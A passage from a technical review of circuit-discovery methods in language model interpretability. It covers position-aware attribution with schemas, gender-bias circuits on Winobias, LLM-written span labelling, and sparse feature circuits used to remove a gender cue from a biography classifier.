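The dataset combines 33 pairs of templates with 32 professions, each of which is a single token and associated with a gender stereotype. The table shows the four types of prompt made from one template, with Llama-3-8B's accuracy on each type. "Anti" means the right answer goes against the stereotype, and "Pro" means the right answer agrees with it.

| Type | First part of the prompt | Right answer | Accuracy |
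|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Female | The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she… | doctor | 34.5% |
| Pro-Female | The nurse offered apples to the doctor because she… | nurse | 81.6% |
| Anti-Male | The nurse offered apples to the doctor because he… | nurse | 51.9% |
| Pro-Male | The doctor offered apples to the nurse because he… | doctor | 79.2% |

On Anti-Female prompts, the model gives the biased answer 64.8% of the time. Haklay and colleagues used only the prompts where it did, because they were looking for the components behind the bias. The metric is still the logit of the right profession minus the logit of the wrong one, so the full model's score is negative on all of these prompts.

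For this task they used mean ablation instead of counterfactual prompts. With a counterfactual, a component whose activation doesn't change gets a score of zero, so the choice of counterfactual determines which components the search can find. Changing "she" to "he" keeps the professions the same, so the search would miss components that only carry information about professions. Swapping "doctor" and "nurse" keeps the pronoun the same, so it would miss components that only carry information about the pronoun. Either choice would find only part of the circuit that resolves the pronoun.

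The replacement activations were instead averages over 16 examples from all four types. The pronoun and the order of the professions vary across these examples, so ablation removes information about both. All the professions are single tokens, so the four versions of a template have the same length and their activations can be averaged position by position.

Circuits found with schemas again reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than pooled circuits. The human-written schema generally did best, and Haklay and colleagues think the search picks up important components earlier when it uses this schema.

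The soft faithfulness scores dropped sharply as the first edges entered the circuit, then rose. If the full model has a logit difference of −2 and the circuit has +1, the score is 1/(−2) = −0.5. A negative score like this means that the circuit gives the right answer, "doctor", a higher logit than "nurse", even though the full model outputs "nurse" on every prompt in the dataset. Circuits around that size did often output the right profession, but the biased answer returned with more edges. The effect was strongest in the circuits that distinguish positions.

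Haklay and colleagues suggest that the circuit includes components that influence both answers, but they did not examine individual components. The search method may also contribute. It ranks edges by absolute score, so it adds an edge that favours "doctor" as readily as one that favours "nurse", and edges that favour "doctor" could dominate among the first edges added. Either way, these small circuits explain the bias poorly because they don't show it.

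They aren't necessarily less biased models either. In each dataset, the right answer is always in the same place, so a circuit that just favours the first profession would correctly answer every prompt like the one about apples. Running the circuit on the paired templates, where the second profession is the answer, would test this. That would need a schema with labels such as "first profession" and "second profession" in place of "correct answer" and "wrong answer".

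### One order for every prompt

The requirement that spans keep the same order caused the biggest practical problem. IOI prompts begin with either "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary", followed by a clause in which John gives Mary something. Researchers call these two orders ABBA and BABA, after the order in which the names appear. Attention heads only read from earlier positions, so the second name in the opening can attend to the first but not the reverse. An edge from the IO span ("Mary") to the S1 span (the first "John") therefore exists in the abstract graph for ABBA prompts but not in the one for BABA prompts.

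Haklay and colleagues wrote a second nine-span schema for BABA prompts and treated the two orders as separate datasets. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also separates them, but does so to compare variants of a task.

A single schema could cover both orders if it put the two names in one span, such as "Mary and John". But an edge's score for that span would then be the sum of its scores at the two names. An edge that scores 0.5 at "Mary" and −0.4 at "John" would score only 0.1, and the circuit would no longer distinguish the name the model should copy from the one it should avoid.

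Labelling the names by order, as "first name" and "second name", would keep them in separate spans, but each span would contain the subject in some prompts and the indirect object in others. If each order makes up half of the data, an edge that scores 0.6 at the indirect object and 0 at the subject would average 0.3 at both spans, which is the same dilution that the schema was supposed to prevent.

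The rule may be stricter than the IOI circuit needs. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the important connections run from the names to later words, whichever name comes first. Examples are the connections from "Mary" to the end of the prompt and from the first "John" to the second. An alignment that matched spans by role and dropped only the connections between the two names could probably combine the datasets. Haklay and colleagues mention relaxing the order requirement as future work.

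Optional phrases are easier to handle, because a span can be empty. For example, a schema might have a span for an extra sentence like "Mary had a good day", which only half of the prompts contain. For a prompt without the sentence, an edge in that span maps to no token-level edges and adds nothing to the sum, but the formula still divides by the total number of prompts. An edge that scores 0.6 wherever the sentence appears would therefore average 0.3, and the search might drop it even though it matters in every prompt that has the sentence.

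### Long and short spans

Inside a span, a schema pools scores just as EAP does over a whole prompt, so both faults of pooling can return on a smaller scale. If an edge scores 0.6 at "offered" and −0.5 at "apples", its score for the span "offered apples to" is close to zero. Long spans also have an advantage in the ranking, because the formula adds scores rather than averaging them. A value edge from "to the store," to "gave a drink" that scores 0.05 for each of the 12 pairs of tokens totals 0.6 and outranks an edge that scores 0.5 for the one pair it connects.

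Mapping the abstract circuit back to the prompt can also add unnecessary connections. If only the connection from "store" to "gave" matters, the circuit still includes the other 11. This makes the circuit larger, and readers can tell only that information moved from one phrase to the other.

A schema can range from a single span for the whole prompt to a separate span for every token. The table compares these two extremes with the human-written schema, using the prompt about Mary and John.

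| Number of spans | Token-level edges behind one value edge | Prompts that share the schema |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | Any |
| 9 | 1 to 12 | IOI prompts with the indirect object first |
| 14 | 1 | Prompts of the same length and structure |

With one span covering all 14 positions, a value edge includes every pair in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token, which is 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 pairs. This schema fits any text but amounts to pooling. With one span per token, as in the twelve-span schema for Greater-Than, nothing cancels within a prompt and the circuit includes only the necessary edges, but the prompts have to line up token for token.

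A good schema should therefore use short spans where the computation depends on exact words and longer ones elsewhere. For IOI, grammar and a detailed earlier circuit both indicate that the names are the important words. For a new task, researchers may not know which words matter until they have found the circuit. Haklay and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for schemas and that it is unclear which kinds best balance circuit size and faithfulness.

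### How far schemas reach beyond templates

The IOI prompts come from 15 templates and the Winobias prompts from 33 pairs of templates, while Greater-Than has only one template. The Winobias sentences also differ in their verbs and in what follows the pronoun. But the prompts within each dataset still share one underlying structure. Every IOI prompt, for example, has two names, an event and a second mention of one name, in a known order. The results are good evidence that position-aware circuits can tolerate differences in length and wording, but they provide little evidence about text in which the parts themselves vary.

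Combining templates may be a mistake even within a task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each one separately. It tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. If this is right, a schema circuit for 15 IOI templates might be a blend of several circuits, with some edges that matter in only a few templates. The high hard faithfulness on mixed prompts doesn't rule this out, since a blend could still produce the right name. Separate faithfulness scores for each template would be more informative, as would a test on a template left out of the search.

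In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used PEAP without schemas to look for the circuits that language models use to rate natural text. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, how similar two sentences are, and how positive a Yelp review is. Each prompt contained the text, followed by a fixed question such as "On a scale of 1 to 5, how positive is this review?" and the word "Rating:".

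To combine prompts of different lengths, they counted positions from the end. This puts "Rating:" and each word of the fixed question in the same place in every prompt, but the reviews still don't line up. The token 40 places from the end might be a verb in one review and part of a restaurant's name in the next. In tasks with two texts, the position of the first also depends on the length of the second. A schema with spans for the first text, the second text and the words of the question would fix that, but it would pool everything within each text.

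Their pairs of prompts also had to match in length. For Yelp, they paired five-star reviews with one-star reviews that had the same number of tokens, which left between 145 and 200 pairs. The two reviews in a pair don't otherwise correspond word by word, so PEAP's subtraction compares unrelated words throughout.

Feldhus and colleagues corrected for one form of cancellation that the schema formula does not prevent. The original prompt should be rated higher in half of their pairs, and the replacement in the other half. The same edge can therefore have a positive score in one pair and a negative score in another, and a plain average would be near zero. Before adding up the scores, they multiplied each pair's scores by +1 or −1, depending on which prompt the model rated higher.

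The resulting circuits were small. They studied five models on five tasks, and in 21 of the 25 combinations, 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating between the two prompts. But their test started from the replacement prompt and restored edges to their values on the original. A restored edge in a late layer carries a value that the full model computed, so it can bring back the answer even if the circuit leaves out the earlier steps. Haklay and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, which is a harder test.

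Counting from the end may work well here because so much of the attribution is near the prediction, where the prompts line up. It would be less suitable for finding which parts of a review the model relies on. A schema could not do much better. Reviews share no internal structure, so the only label that fits them all is "review", and the schema has to treat each one as a single long span, which again pools the scores within it.

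## Schemas written and applied by a language model

Writing a schema by hand requires knowledge of both the task and the model, and someone then has to mark the spans in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had a large language model do both. They describe the result as fully automated, although people still chose the metric for each task and sorted the IOI prompts by the order of the two names.

### Writing the schema

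The pipeline draws three groups of five prompts from the dataset. The language model receives one group at a time and proposes a schema for it, without any sample schemas. It then receives all 15 prompts and the three candidate schemas, and merges the candidates into one. The instructions require the spans to follow a fixed order and cover every token. Each span must have a short title and a description, and the final token must have its own span.

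Next, the language model applies the merged schema to the 15 prompts. If a labelling breaks a rule, the pipeline reports the error and the model tries again, moving on after three failed attempts. If the schema works on fewer than 12 of the 15 prompts (80%), the pipeline lists the problems and starts over.

Haklay and colleagues give an example schema that divides the IOI prompt "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to" into eight spans. In order, the spans are "While", "Jason and Crystal" (labeled "Primary Subjects"), "were commuting to the hospital", the comma, the second "Jason", "gave", "a kiss" and "to".

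These divisions make grammatical sense, but an edge's scores at "Jason" and "Crystal" can cancel, which the human-written schemas avoid by separating the names.

### Labelling the prompts

Once a schema passes, the language model labels every prompt in the dataset, one request at a time. A program checks that all the spans are present and in order, with no extras, that each token belongs to exactly one span, and that the tokens in a span are consecutive. If a check fails, the next request includes a description of the error. The program rejects empty spans at first but accepts them if several attempts produce nothing better.

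A prompt that never gets a valid labelling drops out of the data. Haklay and colleagues accept a run (one schema applied to the whole dataset) if at least 90% of the prompts get a valid labelling. With 500 prompts for finding the circuit and 500 for testing it, a run needs at least 1,000 requests.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet met these thresholds, while Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not. All three models date from 2024, so the failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

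### The saliency mask

The plain pipeline bases the schema on the text alone, with no information about the model whose circuit is being sought. A second version adds a mask that marks the tokens with the most influence on that model's output. Let e_t be the embedding of the token at position t and m the metric. The token's saliency score is

s(t) = ‖e_t · ∂m/∂e_t‖

This is the size of the embedding times its gradient. A softmax turns the scores for a prompt of n tokens into shares that sum to 1, and the mask marks every token whose share is above 1/n:

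mask(t) = 1 if exp(s(t)) / Σ_i exp(s(i)) > 1/n, and 0 otherwise

If all tokens had equal scores, each share would be 1/n. If four tokens score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their shares are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, so only the first exceeds the threshold of 0.25. If every score were 100 times smaller, the shares would be about 0.2531, 0.2506, 0.2481 and 0.2481, and the mask would mark the first two. The mask therefore depends on the scale of the metric, and it may be stricter for a logit difference than for a difference in probability.

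The language model sees the mask only while it writes the schema. It is instructed to give a marked token its own span if that token, or its role, is marked in many prompts. The mask marked the first two names and the repeated name in all five sampled IOI prompts. It also marked a comma in two of them, but the instruction should keep the comma from getting its own span. The resulting schema had ten spans, including separate ones for "First Person" and "Second Person".

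The mask did not mark the final "to" in any of the five prompts, even though the model makes its prediction there. The score measures how much the metric depends on a token's own embedding. Using a different preposition might therefore change the metric little, even when attention heads at that position are essential. The rule about the final token corrects for this, but only at the end of the prompt. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, heads also store information at the word after the subject's first mention. In these prompts that word is "and", which the mask marked only twice.

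Haklay and colleagues also tried patching each token's embedding and adding up the attribution scores of all components at each position. The second measure does count the computation done at a position, and it led to similar schemas, so leaving that computation out may matter little in practice. They chose the gradient method because the other two need extra data for the replacement activations.

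### One span or two for the start year

The mask can change how the pipeline divides a prompt into spans. For a Greater-Than prompt that begins "The war lasted from the year 1741", the pipeline put the whole start year in one span without the mask, but with it separated "17" from "41", as the human-written schema does.

The counterfactual changes 1741 to 1701, so the two prompts and their activations are identical up to and including "17". An edge between two components at "17" therefore scores exactly zero, and adding that zero to the edge's score at "41" doesn't affect the ranking. But if the search selects the edge, the circuit includes it at both tokens, and the copy at "17" makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

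This probably explains why the plain schema did worse than the masked one in small circuits. The plain schema did better in larger circuits, but Haklay and colleagues don't explain why. The masked schema did not differ significantly from the human one.

### Validity and correctness

Validity is the share of prompts whose labels pass the automatic checks. Correctness is the share of the language model's spans that match those a person marked in each template using the same schema. Haklay and colleagues ran the pipeline three times in each setting and measured correctness for the run they chose.

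| Model and dataset | Valid, plain (three runs) | Correct, plain | Valid, masked (three runs) | Correct, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI (ABBA) | 48.1%, 92.4%, 88.8% | 88.3% | 88.5%, 98.7%, 65.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI (BABA) | 87.2%, 55.1%, 98.0% | 91.7% | 98.4%, 87.5%, 93.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 98.8%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, IOI (ABBA) | 99.9%, 96.7%, 99.8% | 96.0% | 95.1%, 88.1%, 92.9% | 96.3% |
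| Llama-3-8B, IOI (BABA) | 96.1%, 62.6%, 77.9% | 81.5% | 98.2%, 96.9%, 95.4% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias (answer first) | 98.5%, 96.0%, 77.6% | 89.0% | 96.5%, 71.4%, 95.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias (answer second) | 76.6%, 99.9%, 93.5% | 97.9% | 58.7%, 98.2%, 93.5% | 95.4% |

Fourteen of the 42 runs fell below the 90% threshold. Every setting had at least one successful run, but a user who ran the pipeline only once would have failed about a third of the time. With the mask, the labels' correctness rose in three settings, fell in three and stayed the same in one.

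The published paper is slightly inconsistent about which run its main results use. According to the text, it is the run with the highest validity, but according to a caption, it is the first run. For the plain schema on ABBA prompts in GPT-2 small, the first run had a validity of only 48.1% and the summary figure is 92.4%, which fits the text. But in three other settings, the summary figure differs from the best run by 1 to 4.7 percentage points.

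With ten spans, a correctness of 88.3% would mean a little over one wrong span per prompt. That may overstate the number of mistakes, because one misplaced token can make two neighbouring spans wrong. The human answer can also be debatable. In "had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to", the word "and" could go with the comma in a span called "Punctuation" or with "afterwards" in "Time Transition".

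### How the circuits compare

Like circuits from human-written schemas, circuits from automatic schemas reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than pooled circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they closely matched the circuits from the human-written schema. On Winobias, the mask consistently improved the automatic schemas' results and made them comparable to the human schema's, although the human schema still did best overall.

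The results for all three runs show no significant difference between the plain, masked and human schemas, so it is safer to call them equal. The automatic schemas' slight lead on IOI in Llama-3-8B would otherwise be the strongest evidence that a language model can write better schemas than people.

The language model's training data may also have covered these tasks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, and it listed individual attention heads and their published roles. A model that has memorized those roles could write a good IOI schema without inferring anything from the prompts.

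The schemas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model, don't look like simple recall, because one put both names in the same span and another didn't split the year in the Greater-Than task. These mistakes don't rule out memory, though, since Haklay, Prakash and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 also made mistakes about a circuit it had memorised. A task without a published circuit would be a better test of whether the model relies on memory.

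### Labels that are valid but wrong

The automatic checks cannot detect whether a span contains the right words. Haklay and colleagues keep prompts with valid but incorrect labels because they see no feasible way to filter these prompts out automatically in general datasets. They expect such errors to affect the circuit's faithfulness.

That is reasonable for occasional mistakes. Suppose an edge scores 0.6 at a name and 0 elsewhere. If the name is mislabeled in 10% of prompts, the edge's average score for the right span falls to 0.54, and the remaining 0.06 goes to another span. The search would probably still find the edge.

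A consistent mistake is harder to detect. Suppose the language model always labels "afterwards" as part of "Main Event", in the prompts used to find the circuit and in those used to test it. The search can then select the edges that matter at "afterwards", and the circuit will include them in every test prompt. Faithfulness stays high, but someone reading the circuit would wrongly conclude that the model being studied uses information about the argument between the two people.

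### Which prompts drop out

Removing invalid prompts makes the data more regular. If the 15 IOI templates are equally common, each supplies about 6.7% of the prompts. A schema could fail on an entire template and still pass the 90% threshold, and the circuit would then describe only the other 14. Haklay and colleagues test all circuits on the prompts that are valid in every run being compared. This keeps the comparison fair, but the scores don't cover the prompts that were hardest to label.

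In more varied text, the prompts that drop out would probably be those with unusual structure, the same prompts that schemas are supposed to make usable. Choosing the run with the highest validity may also favour coarse schemas. A schema with one span for the final token and another for everything before it would almost always be valid, but it would pool nearly all the scores.

### Whether the spans match the computation

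A faithful circuit does not prove that its schema divides the prompt the way the model does. In Llama-3-8B, three kinds of schema gave similar results on IOI, so faithfulness gives little reason to prefer one. Measured faithfulness also depends on the ablation. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the IOI circuit is much less faithful than originally claimed when tested more precisely. It argues that the type of ablation determines the task the circuit has to perform, and therefore which circuit is best. The choice of schema could also determine the task and the best circuit.

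It takes separate evidence to show that the model under study uses a span the way its title suggests. The instructions tell the language model to describe each span by its grammar, meaning or another relevant aspect, and not to mention the mask. If the mask marks "afterwards", the language model can create a span for it and call it "Time Transition". The gradient shows that the word affects the metric, but nobody has tested whether the model under study uses it to track time.

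Recent work on agents, language models that plan and run their own experiments, suggests that such tests matter. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits whose components had known roles. The agents proposed a role for each component, wrote code to test it by intervening on the model, and revised the proposal if the test failed. The best agent identified the correct role type, out of five, for 79% of components. The agents' written descriptions were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

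The stronger agents usually based their ideas on what they had observed, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro described correctly fell from 83% to 69%. They also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribed steps, and it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. It based four of its explanations on the example inputs and outputs, without loading the model.

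The schema pipeline has no comparable test of its labels, but it could check its span boundaries with scores it already has, because PEAP scores every edge at every token before adding the scores within a span. If the important edges have similar scores at each token in a span, grouping those tokens loses little information. If the scores differ sharply or have opposite signs, as they might at "Jason" and "Crystal", the span should be split. This would test whether the boundaries fit the model's computation, but not whether the titles are accurate.

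## Sparse feature circuits pooled over positions: classifying biographies

Biographies, like reviews, share no internal structure that a schema could divide into matching spans. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore pooled scores by adding them up over all token positions. They scored features, which are much smaller units than attention heads or MLPs. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often has one recognisable meaning, such as "words about nursing".

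### Features and error terms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each v is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. The number f(x) in front of it is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error term, the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct.

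Suppose x is (3.1, 0.9) and b is zero. If the feature (1, 0) has an activation of 2.5 and the feature (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 1, the reconstruction is (3.1, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1).

Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the total activation of the features, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, on about 2 billion tokens of varied text. One SAE covers the token embeddings, and each layer has three more, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Every SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of entries in the activation. The average number of features active on a token ranges from 3 to 215 across the SAEs.

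To label a feature, people look at the text where it is most active and at the next tokens whose probabilities change most when they ablate it. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons (single entries of an activation vector) from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Among the 30 most important units for the biography task, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

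### Features as nodes of the graph

To put features into the computation graph, Marks and colleagues replace x with the sum on the right-hand side of the equation. The two are equal, so the model's output stays the same, but each feature activation and each error term is now a separate quantity with its own gradient. Changing a feature's activation moves x along the direction v, so the gradient for feature i is

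∂m/∂f_i = v_i · ∂m/∂x

This works only if the software treats the error term as a constant. The error is x minus the reconstruction, so if the software recomputed it whenever a feature changed, the error would cancel the change, x would stay the same, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

A feature's attribution score is the change in its activation times the gradient, as in attribution patching. To make the score more accurate, Marks and colleagues use gradients at ten points between the two activations. EAP-IG also uses intermediate points, but between the two inputs rather than between the two values of the node being scored. Marks and colleagues keep the nodes whose absolute score exceeds a threshold and use a similar estimate to select the edges between them.

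Error terms are nodes too, so the graph accounts for the whole activation. But each error node is an unlabelled vector of 512 numbers, so a circuit that depends on error nodes may reproduce the behaviour well while leaving part of it unexplained.

### Adding up a feature's scores

Marks and colleagues have separate rules for templated and non-templated data. If matching positions play the same role in every prompt, they average each node's score position by position, and the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. Otherwise, they first add a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt and then average over prompts:

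score(i) = (1/|D|) · Σ_x Σ_t (score of feature i at position t in prompt x)

Each feature then appears in the circuit once, however many tokens it acts on.

Summing over positions does less harm to a narrow feature than to an attention head, because the feature is inactive at most positions. For example, a classifier should label the biography "She trained as a nurse and now lectures" as "nurse". The table has invented scores for three features in an attention head's output. A positive score means the feature supports the right label.

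| Word | "Female words" feature | "Nursing" feature | "Academia" feature | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| nurse | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| lectures | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

The pooled score of the whole output is only 0.2, because "lectures" offsets most of what the other two words contribute. The features keep these effects separate. Unlike a head's pooled score, their labels also give some information about position, since a "nursing" feature must have acted at a word about nursing.

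Both faults of pooling can still affect features, because a feature may be weakly active on many tokens and later layers may use it differently in different contexts. Pooling also discards the order of events. If a feature for "she" feeds a feature for "nurse", the pooled circuit does not show which mention of "she" it came from.

### Zero ablation without pairs

Even with pooling, attribution scores normally require a counterfactual prompt of the same length, which nobody can easily write for a whole biography. For single inputs, Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of setting a node to zero:

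effect = m(x with the node set to 0) − m(x)

Zero is a more natural replacement value for an SAE feature than for a head. A feature is zero on most tokens, so setting it to zero means that the feature is absent, whereas a head's output is rarely zero. Setting an error node to zero replaces the true activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

The drawback of scoring without pairs is that nothing cancels what two prompts have in common. Suppose that m is the log probability of "is" after "The teacher", and that the counterfactual is "The teachers". A feature for "noun after *the*" is equally active in both prompts, so its paired score is zero. Setting the feature to zero could greatly lower the probability of "is", since the model may no longer predict a verb. The paired circuit describes how the model distinguishes singular from plural, while the unpaired circuit also includes whatever makes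 the model predict a verb.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million varied prompts by multiplying each activation by its gradient, which is the one-step estimate for zero ablation. Seventeen neurons ranked among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of the prompts. Shilov and colleagues called these neurons "always on" and removed them from the groups they had found. Contrasting similar prompts would probably have filtered out many of them automatically.

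Counterfactual activations also gave better circuits than mean activations in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a circuit-model distance of 0.03 with counterfactuals and 0.28 with means (0 is best). Part of this gap may come from the test, which also used counterfactuals to ablate everything outside the circuit.

A metric with two competing answers can restore some of the contrast. For the biography classifier, the metric is the negative log probability of the right label. A feature that pushes the classifier towards "nurse" on every biography lowers this metric for nurses and raises it for professors. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier is equally confident about both, the feature's average score is close to zero. Next-word prediction on ordinary text lacks this balance.

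### Subject-verb agreement, where positions line up

Marks and colleagues tested the method on templated sentences with paired inputs before applying it to biographies. Pythia-70M had to predict the verb form that agrees with the subject.

| Structure | Example | Right verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
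| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Ablating a few of the circuit's feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, but achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

The comparison favours feature circuits because they can include error nodes, each containing 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and report circuits without error nodes as well. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained words that the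 search had not seen.

For sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, they labelled every feature in a smaller circuit of 86 nodes, including error nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the relative clause. Attention then carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features, so the model seems to treat the two structures similarly.

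This account depends on positions, because a circuit found with pooled scores would contain the same kinds of features but would not show that the number moves from the subject to the end of the clause.

The 86-node circuit, the part that people have read and labelled, has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it recovers about a fifth of the behaviour. This is much less than in the main results, where fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour. Those results are averages over four structures, which may account for some of the difference.

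### The biography experiment

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. The task is to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Marks and colleagues used this task to test whether a circuit can help remove an unwanted cue from a classifier.

They trained the classifier on an "ambiguous" set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so either profession or gender predicts every label. They tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier averages Pythia-70M's residual stream near the end of the model over all tokens in the biography, then applies logistic regression, which is the only part that is trained.

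Marks and colleagues call their procedure SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming.

1. Find a circuit for the classifier's predictions on the ambiguous set, with zero ablation and scores added over positions.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the logistic regression on the same ambiguous set.

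The circuit had 67 features, of which 55 were judged irrelevant. One of those 55 is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. The 12 features that were kept include one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender (counting "nurse" as female), so a classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

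| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. Ablating the 55 features removed nearly all of that reliance and required no examples of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on the ambiguous set could have restored it, since gender still predicts every label there, but the gender score fell slightly further. This suggests that the averaged activations retained little usable information about gender.

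Selecting features by human judgement also compared well with selecting them from data. The fourth row shows the result of ablating the 55 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. Profession accuracy is the same as with SHIFT, but SHIFT's accuracy on the worst group is 13 points higher.

The neuron baseline is less informative. Agreement circuits needed far more neurons than features, so ablating 55 neurons is hardly equivalent to ablating 55 features. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT itself with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

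### What the accuracy says about the circuit

The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the circuit contains most of the features through which gender affects the classifier. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit, because SHIFT ablates 55 features and leaves everything else in the model running, including thousands of features outside the circuit. The 88.5% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the 12 remaining features are enough to recognise a profession. An ordinary faithfulness test of those 12 would show whether they are. SHIFT doesn't use the circuit's edges either, so its success is not evidence that they are correct.

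Nor does the experiment show that positions are unimportant in general. SHIFT removes a feature wherever it occurs, so it needs only a list of features. The classifier also averages over tokens before making its decision, which makes the task unusually well suited to pooling. For a biography of n tokens, a feature in the final averaged activations affects the classifier's logit by

f_i · (v_i · w) / n

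at each token, where w is the vector of weights in the logistic regression. Only f_i varies with position, and it is never negative. The feature's effects therefore have the same sign at every token in the biography and cannot cancel. Features in earlier layers have no such guarantee.

The people who judged the features had also built the ambiguous set, so they knew gender was the unwanted cue. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance. A stricter test would have the 67 features judged by people who know only that the classifier should identify professions. They would probably still reject a feature for female names, but they might think a subtler cue, such as a writing style common in one profession's biographies, was relevant.

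### How much the SAEs miss

Marks and colleagues report that SAE errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but their detailed results include one attention SAE with an error of 17%.

The share of variance an SAE explains can be a poor guide to how much its error terms matter. Another test is to replace an activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. For the MLP output in layer 2, the SAE explains 99% of the variance but recovers only 88% of the performance that the model loses when that output is set to zero. Leaving out the remaining 1% of the variance therefore hurts performance 12% as much as removing the whole output.

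For SHIFT, this means that some information about gender could be in the error terms, where nobody can label it. The low gender score after the edit suggests that they contained little of it in this case, but a harder classification task might leave more there.

### SAE features in the benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features in the second track of MIB, which is about locating variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the right answer is A in one question and C in another. If a set of features stores the position, copying their values from the second question into the first should make the model answer C. The score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted output.

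Two of the methods in the table use training to select which units to swap, one from the entries of the activation vector and the other from SAE features. The third method learns new directions for each variable. The scores are averages over layers.

| Model and variable | Plain entries | SAE features | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, position of the answer (ARC) | 63 | 54 | 76 |
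| Llama-3.1 8B, position of the answer (ARC) | 69 | 55 | 74 |
| Gemma-2 2B, answer letter (object colours) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, carried digit in addition | 52 | 41 | 52 |
| Gemma-2 2B, continent of a city | 63 | 64 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, continent of a city | 64 | 64 | 69 |

SAE features at best perform within a point of plain entries, and they often do about ten points worse. This weakens the case that features are the natural units of a model's computation. The learned directions did best, which suggests that useful directions exist but SAEs don't reliably find them.

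The result has less bearing on SHIFT, where a person has to recognise the unwanted cue from the features alone. In the benchmark, researchers already know the variable and have training data that isolates it, so the units don't need to be interpretable. The benchmark also has no direct comparison between feature circuits and other kinds, because its baselines for finding circuits did not include SAE features.

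### Neurons as an alternative

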